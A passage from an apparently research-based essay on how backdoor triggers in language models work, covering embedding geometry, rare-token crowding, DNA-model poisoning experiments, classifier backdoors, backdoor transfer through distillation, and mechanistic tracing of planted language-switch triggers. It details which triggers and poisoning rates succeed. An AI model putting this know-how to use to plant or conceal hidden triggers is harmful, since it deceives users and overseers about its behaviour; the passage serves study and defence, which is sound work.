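Token embeddings cannot all be strictly orthogonal, because there are far more tokens than dimensions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 tokens, about one in 31, could have mutually orthogonal embeddings. Ordinary text uses far more than 4,096 tokens, and their embeddings almost certainly span the whole space. In Manoj and Blum's terms, $k$ would then equal $d$, and a linear classifier on single embeddings would have zero spare capacity.

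Near-orthogonality is easy to come by, though. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. By the $k/d$ rule for random vectors, an average of $1/d$ of a random vector's squared length lies along any single direction, so the typical cosine between two random vectors is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} = \frac{1}{64} \approx 0.016.$$

The closest of 128,000 random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with a given one. A gate that scores 1 on its own token would therefore score about 0.07 on the nearest other token, well below any sensible threshold. But small overlaps can add up over a long text. If a gate added up its scores on 1,000 random embeddings, the total would typically be $\sqrt{1000}/64$, or about 0.5.

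This arrangement, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their vectors overlap slightly, is called superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied it in a simplified model in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. When the model represents all features, the squared overlap between their vectors falls in proportion to $1/d$, as it does for random vectors. Liu and colleagues also analysed four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them. This supports the random-vector estimate as an average over the vocabulary, but a group of rare tokens could still overlap much more than the average.

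Superposition also makes it possible to calculate how much rarity helps by itself. Suppose that every embedding has length 1. A training step on the trigger's embedding $u$ changes a linear gate's score on a clean token $j$ in proportion to their inner product, $u\cdot e_j$. If token $j$ makes up a share $p_j$ of clean text, the average squared change over clean text is proportional to

$$I = \sum_j p_j\,(u\cdot e_j)^2.$$

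Each overlap counts only as often as the other token occurs. With random embeddings, the squared overlap is about $1/4096$ for every token except the trigger itself, for which it is 1. If the trigger's own share of clean text is $p_r$, this gives

$$I \approx p_r + \frac{1}{4096}.$$

For a token that makes up 1% of ordinary text, $I$ is about 0.0102. For one that never occurs, it is 0.00024, roughly 40 times less. The geometry is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from rarity. But once a token is rarer than about 1 in 4,096, making it rarer still hardly reduces the interference, because what remains comes from its overlap with other tokens.

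### Why rare tokens crowd together

Real embeddings are not random, and several studies have found that rare tokens have similar embeddings. The main cause is in the output layer. To predict the next token, a language model takes the dot product of its final hidden vector with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities. Many models use the same vectors as embeddings and output vectors, which is called weight tying.

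Let $y_i$ be the correct next token at position $i$, $h_i$ the final hidden vector there, and $p_{r|i}$ the probability that the model gives to token $r$. The gradient for the output vector $w_r$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_r} = -\sum_{i\,:\,y_i = r}(1-p_{r|i})\,h_i + \sum_{i\,:\,y_i\neq r}p_{r|i}\,h_i.$$

Gradient descent moves $w_r$ towards the hidden vectors after which $r$ was the correct next token and away from all the others. For a rare token, the first sum is nearly always empty. The second covers nearly every prediction in the training data, and practically the same ones for any other rare token, so training pushes the vectors of rare tokens in the same direction.

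Gao, He and colleagues (2019) identified this mechanism in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. In a translation model with a shared table, almost every pair of word vectors had a positive cosine. They proved that if some direction has a negative dot product with every final hidden vector, the optimal vector for a token that never appears lies infinitely far out along such a direction. They also showed that, under certain conditions, the optimal vector for a very rare token is close to that for a token that never appears.

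In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) trained a small six-layer model on Wikipedia text and tracked its embedding table from the start. The rarest fifth of the vocabulary was the first to drift away from the rest. Yu and colleagues measured crowding with a score that is 1 when vectors spread evenly in all directions and close to 0 when they bunch up. The score ended at 0.20 for the rare tokens and 0.29 for the whole table. When the researchers instead kept the rare rows fixed at their random starting values, the score for the whole table was 0.74, and the model predicted common tokens no worse.

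A gate can still separate tokens whose embeddings have a high cosine. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that later work found embeddings spread almost evenly around their own average, with the crowding coming mostly from a shift they all share. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a random part of length 1. The cosine between two embeddings is then about $9/10$, but a gate whose weights are orthogonal to the shared vector responds only to the random parts, which have a typical cosine of $1/64$.

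*Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) reports that embeddings group by frequency in encoder models, the family that includes BERT. A shift that only rare tokens share can make a trigger more orthogonal to clean data, which would help a gate tell it from clean text. But the same shift can crowd rare tokens together, making the trigger much harder to tell from other rare tokens.

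Crowding among rare tokens adds little interference on ordinary text. Suppose the trigger has 100 near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.9, and each makes up one in ten million tokens of clean text. Together they add $100\times 10^{-7}\times 0.81$ to $I$, or about 0.000008, which is 3% of the floor. A single common near-duplicate with the same cosine and a share of one in a thousand adds 0.0008, more than three times the floor. The estimate depends on what counts as ordinary text, because a token that is rare in English prose may be frequent in server logs or in Thai.

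### What a shared table changes

A shared table also weakens the guarantee for changes to a single row. Token $r$'s row helps set the score of $r$ as a possible next token at every position, so altering it changes the output on clean text too. The change is negligible as long as $r$ stays improbable. If its probability at some position rises from one in a billion to one in a million, every other token's probability falls by about one part in a million. But if the new row points in a similar direction to common final hidden vectors, the model may start writing $r$ in ordinary answers. Yang and colleagues didn't face this problem, because their classifiers output a label instead of a next token.

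When a model shares one table between its input and output embeddings, a rare token's row also keeps changing between the token's appearances. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a one-billion-parameter model with a shared table, about 70% of the total gradient on the table came from the output side over the first 1,000 training steps. The paper also found that, after training, a shared table resembles the output table of a similar model with two separate tables more than it resembles the input table. So a rare token's embedding in a shared table depends largely on how training suppresses the token as a prediction, and much less on what the token means as input.

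Adam, the variant of gradient descent usually used for training, makes these pushes stronger. It divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) explains that this scales up the updates for rare words more than those for frequent words, which contributes to the crowding. In *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, Kar (2026) calculated the effect on predictions for RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam. A token that appears at regular intervals ends up with a predicted probability below its true frequency. The prediction settles at 77% of the true frequency if the interval is as long as the running average's memory, and at 3% if it is ten times as long. With common settings, only tokens rarer than about 1 in 80,000 reach the first case, and only those rarer than about 1 in 800,000 reach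 the second. Kar's formula covers only an offset added to each token's score, so it is indirect evidence about rows, but it suggests that the downward push on a rare token remains strong after the token has become improbable.

Whether this applies depends on whether the model shares its input and output embedding tables. Lopardo and colleagues note that GPT-2 and BERT share them, while Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep them separate. The Qwen3 models share them up to 4 billion parameters and separate them from 8 billion upwards. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium-sized models that share them. The small models used in experiments are therefore more likely to have crowded rare tokens than the large models to which people hope to generalise the results.

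### Tokens that training hardly touched

With separate input and output embedding tables, the input row of a token that never appears in training receives no gradient. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used this to search for under-trained tokens, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which are in the vocabulary but almost absent from the training text. Such tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer from a different collection of text than the model is trained on. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as under-trained, including 556 tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

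The input rows of rare tokens stay near their starting values, which are usually small, unless training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights towards zero. In one model with public training data, the length of a token's input row tracked how often the token had occurred, over ten orders of magnitude. The output vectors of rare tokens instead share a common direction, as Gao and colleagues predicted, because every prediction pushes them the same way.

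This result only partly supports the argument. Weight decay shortens a row without changing its direction, so a row changed only by weight decay should keep its random initial direction. Its typical cosine to any other row would be $1/64$, which is about as close to orthogonal as the space allows. But the row is also short, so detecting it as a trigger takes large weights. Fine-tuning can lengthen the row if it updates the embedding table, and the rescaling step inside each layer may partly compensate for the short length.

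Short embedding vectors can also look clustered when their directions differ. Two vectors of length 0.01 are never more than 0.02 apart, even if they point in opposite directions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, identified 7,895 tokens that language models failed to repeat, spell or count the letters of, and observed that such tokens tend to cluster in the embedding space. In models with separate input and output embedding tables, some of that clustering may only reflect closeness to zero, so distance alone can't show whether rare tokens share a direction.

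*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) is weaker evidence against the crowding results than it first appears. It reports that rare tokens keep a more diffuse distribution, but it measures how far a single token's embedding moves between stages of training. Rare tokens' embeddings could all move a long way together, so this is weak evidence that they are distinct from one another. The paper also reports that frequent tokens have shorter embeddings, which conflicts less with Land and Bartolo's claim about length than it seems to. In the shared table that Lopardo and colleagues examined early in training, length rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and fell beyond that. The rarest tokens can therefore have the shortest vectors even if very frequent tokens have shorter vectors than moderately rare ones.

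These findings support rare activity much more firmly than near-orthogonality to clean data or distinctness. Near-orthogonality is plausible, especially for tokens that training hardly updated, but a rare token with a common near-synonym lacks it. In models with a shared table, many rare tokens probably lack distinctness.

### Strings without a row of their own

Each of Yang and colleagues' triggers had a single embedding row. Most triggers in experiments on current language models, such as "abc123" and the DEPLOYMENT trigger, are rare combinations of several tokens. If "abc" and "123" each made up one in 100,000 tokens and occurred independently, "123" would directly follow "abc" about once in ten billion tokens. But both tokens also appear separately in clean text, so changing either one's row changes the output on clean inputs that contain it.

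A linear gate on the embeddings alone can detect such a combination only crudely. Suppose each of two pieces contributes 0.5 to the score. The full string then scores 1 and either piece alone scores 0.5, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them, with half the margin that a private row would have. With five equally weighted pieces, any four already score 0.8. The gate also ignores order, so "123abc" scores the same as "abc123". The model has a direction for the whole string only if its early layers build one from the pieces, and the string's rarity doesn't guarantee that this direction will be otherwise unused.

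## What happens when the trigger is a common token, or one never seen before?

A gate on a string like "abc123" may depend on how rare the string is or on how common its tokens are. DNA models are well suited to testing this because they have a tiny vocabulary and researchers can count every token in their training data. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained two kinds of DNA model from scratch and tried to attach a fixed continuation to each of three triggers.

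A DNA language model predicts how a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T continues. One of the two models was a version of Evo 2 with 100 million parameters, in which every letter is a token. The other, GENERator, has 800 million parameters and reads six letters at a time, so its tokens are the $4^6 = 4{,}096$ possible blocks of six letters, called 6-mers, plus a few special markers.

The three triggers were motifs, short patterns of DNA letters. One contained the TATA box, a pattern found in the control regions of many genes. Another was a binding site for CTCF, a protein that helps organise how DNA folds. The third was a nullomer, a sequence that occurs in none of the training genomes. In the altered training examples, a meaningless continuation followed the trigger. It was about 1,000 A's in a row for the TATA box and CTCF triggers, and a short repeating pattern for the nullomer.

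Koilakos and colleagues measured the effect partly by perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a sequence the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ln p_i\Big),$$

which is 1 if the model is certain of every token and 4 if it is guessing evenly among four letters. After a trigger, the clean version of Evo 2 wrote continuations with a perplexity of 3.1 to 3.4. For the altered versions the figure was about 1.01, with all three motifs. They produced the fixed continuation on all 50 prompts in which a trigger followed real DNA, and their perplexity on clean prompts hardly changed.

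In GENERator, the CTCF site and the nullomer worked just as well. The TATA box never worked, even when altered examples made up 2% of the training data.

### Why the TATA box failed

GENERator tokenizes its version of the TATA trigger, ACGCCTATATAT, as ACGCCT and ATATAT. This pair occurred only 462 times in the training data, and Koilakos and colleagues removed those cases. But ATATAT by itself is the third most frequent token, with about 31 million occurrences. The fixed continuation followed it in only about 27,000 altered examples.

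Koilakos and colleagues summarise this imbalance in an exposure ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{adv}}}{N_{\text{nat}}},$$

where $N_{\text{adv}}$ is the number of altered examples and $N_{\text{nat}}$ is how often the trigger's last token occurs naturally. (This $\rho$ is not the share of triggered examples in the earlier theory.) They also recorded the probability that GENERator gave to the first token of the fixed continuation.

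| Trigger | Tokens | $\rho$ | Probability, clean model | Probability, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TATA box | 2 | 0.00087 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 |
| CTCF site | 3 | 0.00446 | 0.0005 | 0.999 |
| Nullomer | 4 | 0.00394 | 0.0003 | 0.998 |

Their explanation is a competition between gradients. Suppose that the model could use only the last token, and let $p$ be the probability it gives to the fixed continuation. Each altered example pushes that continuation's score up in proportion to $1-p$, and each natural occurrence of the token pushes it down in proportion to $p$. The pushes balance when

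$$N_{\text{adv}}(1-p) = N_{\text{nat}}\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{\rho}{1+\rho} \approx \rho.$$

For the TATA box, that gives 0.0009. Adding the 0.0014 that the clean model already assigned brings the total to 0.0023, close to the observed 0.0021, so GENERator behaved almost exactly as if it had learned nothing from ACGCCT.

The same formula predicts less than 0.006 for the other two triggers, where the actual figure was above 0.99, so GENERator must also have used their earlier tokens. $\rho$ therefore measures the strength of the pull against a gate, but it can't explain why a gate succeeds. Once a model uses ACGCCT and ATATAT together, the pull disappears, because the training data contain that pair only with the fixed continuation. Wang and colleagues' lower bounds describe a conflict that no amount of data can remove, whereas here the data were consistent and the model didn't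 learn the rule that fits them.

To find out why the model hadn't learned the rule, Koilakos and colleagues tested the clean GENERator. They replaced one token of a trigger at a time with others of similar frequency and measured how far the predictions for the next token moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Replacing ATATAT moved the predictions by 0.295 on average, and replacing ACGCCT moved them by 0.107. They conclude that the prediction depends mainly on ATATAT and that ACGCCT contributes too little for the model to learn an exception for the pair. Replacing any one of the nullomer's four tokens moved the predictions by at least 0.64.

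The CTCF site weakens this argument. Its three tokens scored 0.113, 0.155 and 0.217, so the first two mattered only slightly more than ACGCCT did, yet GENERator learned to use at least one of them. The test also shows only what the clean model relies on, not what training could have taught it.

Evo 2 is a bigger problem for $\rho$ as a general rule. The last token of its trigger is a single letter, which must have occurred billions of times in the 23.6 billion tokens the model trained on. With at most about 29,000 altered examples, $\rho$ would be around 0.000005, more than a hundred times lower than for the failed trigger. The model still learned all three motifs. A plausible reason is that one letter is almost no help in predicting the next, so a model that reads single letters has to combine many of them from the start. GENERator can predict fairly well from ATATAT alone, since the token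 that most often follows it is another ATATAT. If so, a common token makes a poor trigger when the model already strongly favours a particular next token after it. The comparison is loose, though, because the two models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

The clean prompts show a hint of interference. Koilakos and colleagues tested whether clean-prompt perplexity shifted in each of the six combinations of model and trigger. Only GENERator with the failed TATA trigger showed a significant shift at the usual 0.05 level ($p = 0.004$). The shift must have been small, since they describe the scores as nearly identical. It would fit Flynn and colleagues' finding that a trigger too weak to separate its examples disturbs clean behaviour more than a strong one.

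### A string the model had never seen took longer to learn

Of the triggers the models learned, the nullomer was the hardest, though it should have been the easiest if an unused direction were all that mattered. In Evo 2, the CTCF site reached a hit rate of 80% when altered examples made up about 0.6% of all the training data so far. The nullomer needed 0.69%, slightly more than the TATA box. The gap was wider in GENERator, at 0.55% for the CTCF site and 0.80% for the nullomer. These shares understate the difference because the schedule added altered examples at an increasing rate. In Evo 2, going from 0.6% to 0.69% took roughly 30% more altered examples.

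One reading is that an unused input has no existing feature. The gate $u/s$ works because the trigger already moves the hidden vector a distance $s$ along $u$. For a combination of tokens absent from the training data, $s$ may be close to zero until the early layers learn to recognise it. Genomes contain many imperfect copies of the CTCF site, so a model probably has features for it that a gate can use. These features can't come from the exact string, which occurred only three times in Evo 2's training data and twice in GENERator's before the string was removed.

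This would split the argument's first premise into two requirements. An unused direction keeps interference low, but the model also needs a detector that maps the trigger to that direction, and clean training does not push the model to learn one.

The experiment can't establish this reading, because the nullomer differed from the CTCF site in other ways too. Its continuation was harder to learn. In Evo 2, that continuation was a 20-letter pattern repeated to fill 2,000 letters, compared with 1,000 A's for the CTCF site, and only an exact reproduction counted as a hit. Koilakos and colleagues describe the runs of A's as the easier case. The nullomer was also longer, by one letter in Evo 2 and six in GENERator. Each curve comes from a single training run, so chance could account for some of the gap, especially in Evo 2.

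The nullomer was made of familiar pieces rather than a token the model had never seen. In GENERator, it consisted of the ten-letter unit GGGACTTTCC, repeated twice and then cut off. That unit would appear about 125,000 times in 132 billion letters of random DNA. The nullomer is therefore closer to "abc123" than to an under-trained token like "SolidGoldMagikarp", which has its own embedding row.

### Near matches

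Koilakos and colleagues also changed random letters in the triggers that had worked. In Evo 2, the CTCF gate still opened on 40% of prompts after one change and 8% after two, while the nullomer gate opened on 26% and 0%. GENERator's gates opened more often, on 54% and 27% of prompts for the CTCF site and 86% and 49% for the nullomer.

A gate on several tokens would partly explain GENERator's tolerance. Changing one letter changes only one 6-mer, which leaves three quarters of the nullomer intact but only two thirds of the CTCF site. When Koilakos and colleagues changed two letters, both were in the same token, so just as many tokens stayed intact, but the hit rate still fell by about half. So GENERator's response also depends on how closely the changed token resembles the original. Presumably the model gives 6-mers with similar spelling similar vectors, so that a token one letter off lies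 closer to the original than a token two letters off.

Koilakos and colleagues used fine-tuning to test the effect of near matches that occur naturally. They took a version of Evo 2 with about 7 billion parameters and trained only a small set of added weights on 50,000 stretches of DNA, of which 17,196 overlapped known CTCF sites. They altered a varying share of these, then tested the model on the exact motif, on natural sites that differed from it by up to five letters, and on DNA from elsewhere.

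| Share of CTCF stretches altered | Unaltered CTCF stretches left | Hit rate, exact motif | Firing on near matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16,336 | 11.8% | about 0% |
| 10% | 15,476 | 76.0% | about 0% |
| 20% | 13,757 | 91.4% | 5.2% |
| 40% | 10,318 | 95.6% | 18.8% |
| 100% | 0 | 99.6% | 32.0% |

The gate never opened on DNA from elsewhere, at any share, so only the near matches show how much broader it became.

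The unaltered CTCF stretches served as contrast data, and the model fired on near matches more often as these stretches disappeared. But the number of altered stretches rose at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed to the increase. The description of the method also suggests that some altered stretches kept an imperfect copy of the motif before the run of A's. If so, the model was directly trained to fire on some near matches.

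### Does word frequency matter in the same way?

The TATA result comes from one trigger in one model, and the set-up made the last token unusually important. Every test prompt ended with the trigger, so the fixed continuation had to begin at the next token. In a chat, "abc123" can appear anywhere in the prompt, and other tokens follow it before the answer begins. GENERator's vocabulary is also small, at 4,096 tokens. Each 6-mer appeared about 5.4 million times on average in its training data, so no trigger token was rare by the standards of language. The last tokens of the CTCF site and the nullomer ranked around 1,000th in frequency. ATATAT accounted for about one token in 700, considerably less common than "the" in English, to which Koilakos and colleagues compare it.

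Text classifiers offer a more direct test. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, trained BERT on film reviews with single inserted words as triggers and looked for the smallest share of altered examples that gave a hit rate above 90%. It rose almost in a straight line with the share of ordinary reviews that contained the word. Read in percentages, their fitted lower limit is

$$0.15 + 0.092 \times (\text{share of reviews containing the word}).$$

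As a trigger, a word that no ordinary review contains would need at least 0.15% of the training set, and a word that appears in half of all reviews would need at least 4.75%.

For common words, this comes to about one altered example for every eleven ordinary reviews containing the word, a ratio of 0.09. That is about twenty times the ratio that was enough for the CTCF site in GENERator. The difference makes sense if the pull comes from whatever the trigger shares with clean inputs, because a single word has no earlier token to set it apart. But BERT can't have relied on the word's presence alone, because about half of those eleven reviews have the opposite label and would outweigh the altered example. It may have detected that a word inserted at a random position doesn't fit its sentence, in which case the trigger was the word out of place, which is less common than the word itself.

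*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also found higher hit rates for rarer words. Among "strong", "powerful", "capable" and "vigorous", with 5% of examples altered in each case, the rarest worked best, and clean accuracy fell only slightly for all four. *BadNL* (2020) reports the same tendency but calls the advantage slight, since most words reached a hit rate of nearly 100%. In contrast, *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) found that later fine-tuning did not erase gates on common words more easily than gates on rare ones, contrary to its initial hypothesis. Its altered passages contained five copies of the trigger at random positions, which may be unusual enough to form a distinct cue even when the word is common.

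The language results therefore support the direction of the DNA result, that natural occurrences of a trigger work against its gate. They don't support a sharp threshold in $\rho$, and most of these classifiers also learned common triggers when given enough examples.

### What clean data never touch, they never carry over

Rarity also matters in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities on some set of prompts. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six teachers with known gates on Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions in which the triggers were rare or absent. The teachers showed the gated behaviour on 10% to 93% of triggered prompts, but no student showed it on more than 6%. One of the six triggers, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", was meant to stand for a topic, and it carried over no better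 than the others. A topic can also be rare if the clean data hardly mention it.

They then built triggers from three words that are common separately but seldom occur together, such as "following", "given" and "sentence". A teacher trained to answer in French when all three appeared did so on 92% of triggered prompts. Its student, trained on ordinary Alpaca prompts, answered in French on 63% of triggered prompts and only 2% of prompts without the trigger.

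To check that the common words were responsible, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca prompt that contained any of them. The gate carried over more strongly as they gradually put these prompts back, and most of the effect came from prompts with just one of the three words. Across several ways of choosing the words, their frequency in the clean data correlated positively with transfer. De Muri and colleagues give no coefficient, and no way of choosing the words worked best on every dataset.

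In a linear model, a training step on a clean prompt $h'$ changes the student's weight along the trigger's direction $u$ by a multiple of $u\cdot h'$. If clean prompts have no component along $u$, the student learns nothing about the gate, however many prompts it sees. The overlap that lets the student learn the gate from clean data also makes the gate interfere with clean behaviour.

The French-speaking teacher probably leaked more than necessary. De Muri and colleagues removed every ordinary example containing a trigger word from its training set, so it never learned that one of these words alone should not trigger the behaviour. Including ordinary examples with a single trigger word might have made the teacher's trigger condition more specific and left less leakage for the student to copy.

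*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule isn't absolute. The researchers trained teachers to refuse requests that contained a trigger, then distilled them on 3,000 ordinary questions. When students learned only from the teachers' written answers, almost nothing carried over for any trigger. When students matched the teachers' probabilities, a trigger of three common words carried over best, with an 85.5% refusal rate in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma student. The rare triggers "BadMagic", "86465" and "19152" also reached 41.5% to 46% in that student, compared with at most 5.5% before distillation. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student, the common words reached 69% and the rare triggers only 10.5% to 17%. Most of these figures come from a single training run.

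This may be partly because the rare strings contain digits and words like "magic", which occur in ordinary text. One comparison fits this explanation. When the larger Gemma student's clean data was number sequences instead of questions, "86465" reached 35% and the three common words only 2%, although the Qwen students showed no such contrast. The other possibility is that the strings overlap with clean inputs in the later layers.

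## Does the trigger's signal stay separate in the later layers?

A rare phrase can have its own signal at the embedding level and still act through weights that ordinary text uses. If the phrase makes a model answer in French, that French has to come from the same output layer as any other French the model writes. It therefore helps to divide a gate into three stages. Detection turns the trigger's tokens into a signal that the trigger is present. Transport carries that signal up through the layers, and execution turns it into behaviour.

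Researchers have traced these stages in most detail in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two three-word Latin phrases in the training text, one followed by French and the other by German. Switching language is harmless, and software can measure it. Three studies from 2026 examined what happens inside the models after these phrases. The same five researchers at Inria, a French research institute, wrote all three, so the studies are not independent.

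### How the model recognises the phrase

A linear gate on the embeddings could not tell the French phrase's nine tokens from the same tokens in another order, so the early layers have to combine them. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tested how much order matters in the 8-billion-parameter model. The intact phrase worked on 98.9% of prompts. When its three words were rearranged but each was kept whole, it still worked on at least 96% of prompts in four of the five other orders, and on 69.8% when the order was fully reversed. But when all nine tokens were randomly shuffled, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts. The early layers apparently build each word from its tokens in the right order, then add the words together in a way that depends little on word order.

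To find out where this happens, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching. They first ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and saved its internal vectors. They then ran it on a corrupted version, with noise in place of the trigger's embeddings. In a third run, they repeated the corrupted version but put back one of the saved vectors. If $D$ is the model's preference for French words over English ones, the effect of that vector is

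$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{intact}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

A recovery of 100% means a single hidden vector is enough to restore the switch. For the vector at the phrase's last token, recovery rose steeply between layers 3 and 7 (of 32, numbered from 0).

Information from the other eight tokens can reach the last one only through attention. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads working in parallel, and each head selects earlier positions and copies information from them. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the recovery, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%.

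In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the signal forms early in all three model sizes, at 7.5% to 25% of the model's depth. They compared each real phrase with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length in tokens, so the signal isn't just a reaction to odd Latin. But the exact layers depend on the method. At layer 3, Kulumba and colleagues measured a recovery of 1% when the corrupted run contained noise and 47% when it contained random common English words.

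### Is the signal separate on the way up?

Between layers 8 and 30, hardly any part of the model adds to the signal. The attention part of layer 17 may be an exception, as its recovery averaged 22% but varied widely between prompts. The signal is still necessary throughout, since replacing the hidden vector at the phrase's last token, at any layer, removed nearly the whole effect. This result follows partly from the test's design, because every triggered prompt ended with the phrase and the model computes its next word from that position.

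Kulumba and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, they classified the hidden vector as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the end. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the trigger's signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that distinguishes French from English.

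The evidence is weaker than the word "orthogonal" suggests. The angle could not be measured directly in layers 16 to 29 because the difference between French and English vectors had no stable direction there. The probes are not decisive either, since each was trained on only 30 pairs of sentences, with 4,096 numbers per vector. Many different probes would separate so few examples perfectly, and some of them might have detected the signal. The results do show that a standard probe does not classify the signal as ordinary French.

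A signal that is separate from language identity could still overlap with something else in clean text. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether it does. It uses sparse autoencoders, which aim to recover the concept vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$ from their sum. These small networks rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature, and it is active when it is part of that sum.

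Antoun and colleagues looked for features that were active on the last token of a trigger phrase but not on translation requests or ordinary training text. In one autoencoder at layer 15, one feature was active on nearly all of the 5,000 triggered prompts. These prompts accounted for 99.8% of its activations, which leaves only about ten false alarms, even though the ordinary text came to about 100 million tokens. The same feature was the best detector for both trigger phrases, so it indicates that one of them is present but can't by itself determine which language to write.

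A feature in this kind of autoencoder is a dot product with a threshold, so it is nearly identical to the linear gate in the theory. The result shows that such a gate can work far above the embedding layer, after the model has assembled the phrase from its tokens. This is the most direct support so far for the claim that a rare trigger's signal lies in a region of activation space that clean inputs rarely occupy. But about 1% of the autoencoder's training data contained triggers, which made such a feature easier to learn. The comparison text also lacked deliberate near misses, such as fake Latin phrases, so the feature might well respond to those too.

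Antoun and colleagues tested whether features like this control the behaviour by using ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what changes. Removing the selected features from the same autoencoder cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and removing just one of them caused most of that drop. Adding a selected feature to prompts without the phrase made the model continue 89% of them in French.

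These are the best results from a search over several autoencoders. The search included three others of this type for the hidden vectors at layer 15. One could induce French on only 4% of prompts, and the other two destroyed the switch just by rewriting the hidden vector. Autoencoders of a second type, trained at the same layer on the same data, never induced French on more than 2% of prompts.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on what the attention part or the perceptron of layer 15 adds to the hidden vector. These autoencoders contained near-perfect detectors too, but removing the detectors had almost no effect on the switch. We would expect this if the signal is already in the hidden vector by layer 15, because deleting one layer's contribution leaves everything that earlier layers added.

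When Antoun and colleagues used autoencoders trained without the trigger phrases to rewrite the hidden vectors at layer 15, the rate of switching fell to 16% for French and to zero for German. With similar autoencoders at layer 26, the rates were 75% and 92%. These results would fit a signal that lies outside the directions of ordinary text at layer 15 and moves into them later. However, some autoencoders trained with the phrases also destroyed the switch at layer 15, so the difference may only reflect how well each autoencoder worked.

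### Where the trigger meets ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues used patching to identify two sets of attention heads. To find the trigger heads, they copied a head's output from runs with a real trigger phrase into runs with a fake one, and measured how much more probable the correct French or German continuation became. To find the language heads, they did the same without any trigger, copying from runs on French or German text into runs on English text.

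They then compared the top ten heads on each list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads on the two lists. If the lists share $X$ heads, this is

$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}.$$

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, or five and six shared heads. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists would share about 0.1 heads on average. The lowest index in any of the three models was 0.18, or three shared heads.

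For French, the clearest shared heads are in layers 27 and 30. The head with the greatest overlap also produces similar outputs after a phrase and after ordinary text in the same language. In the two larger models, the cosine between its average outputs in these two cases ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. Its outputs for French and German were much less alike.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language circuits rather than forming isolated ones. But their method favours this result. It selects heads for their effect on the probability of French or German words, so a late head that helps to write any French is likely to count as a trigger head too. They also compare whole heads, which can't rule out separate directions within them. The trigger detector at layer 15 suggests that the model contains something specific to the trigger phrases.

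Removing the shared heads made German harder to predict, both after the phrase and in ordinary German text. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other ways to produce it. That is plausible, but the experiment still doesn't show that the French phrase depends on the shared heads.

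In tests by Kulumba and colleagues, the last layer's perceptron made the largest measured contribution for French, with a recovery of about 62%. Little of a separate trigger signal seems to remain after that layer. Antoun and colleagues found that the best French feature there mostly promotes common French words. Removing the selected features didn't suppress the language switch, and adding them to clean prompts hardly ever induced it. These features seem to reflect a language choice the model has already made.

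### A separate signal through shared parts

The French phrase therefore passes through the 8-billion-parameter model in roughly three stages. In detection, at about layers 3 to 7, attention heads combine the nine tokens into one signal at the last position. In transport, the signal stays in the running total through the middle layers, where probes for French don't pick it up. In execution, the last few layers turn the signal into a preference for French words. Ordinary French text reaches the same late parts of the model by a different route, with a language signal that the probes can read at every layer.

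Shared heads and a separate subspace don't conflict, because a head or a perceptron can respond to many directions. Let $n$ be the direction of ordinary French and $u$ the direction of the trigger, with $n$ and $u$ orthogonal. In simplified form, a late component could compute the preference for French as

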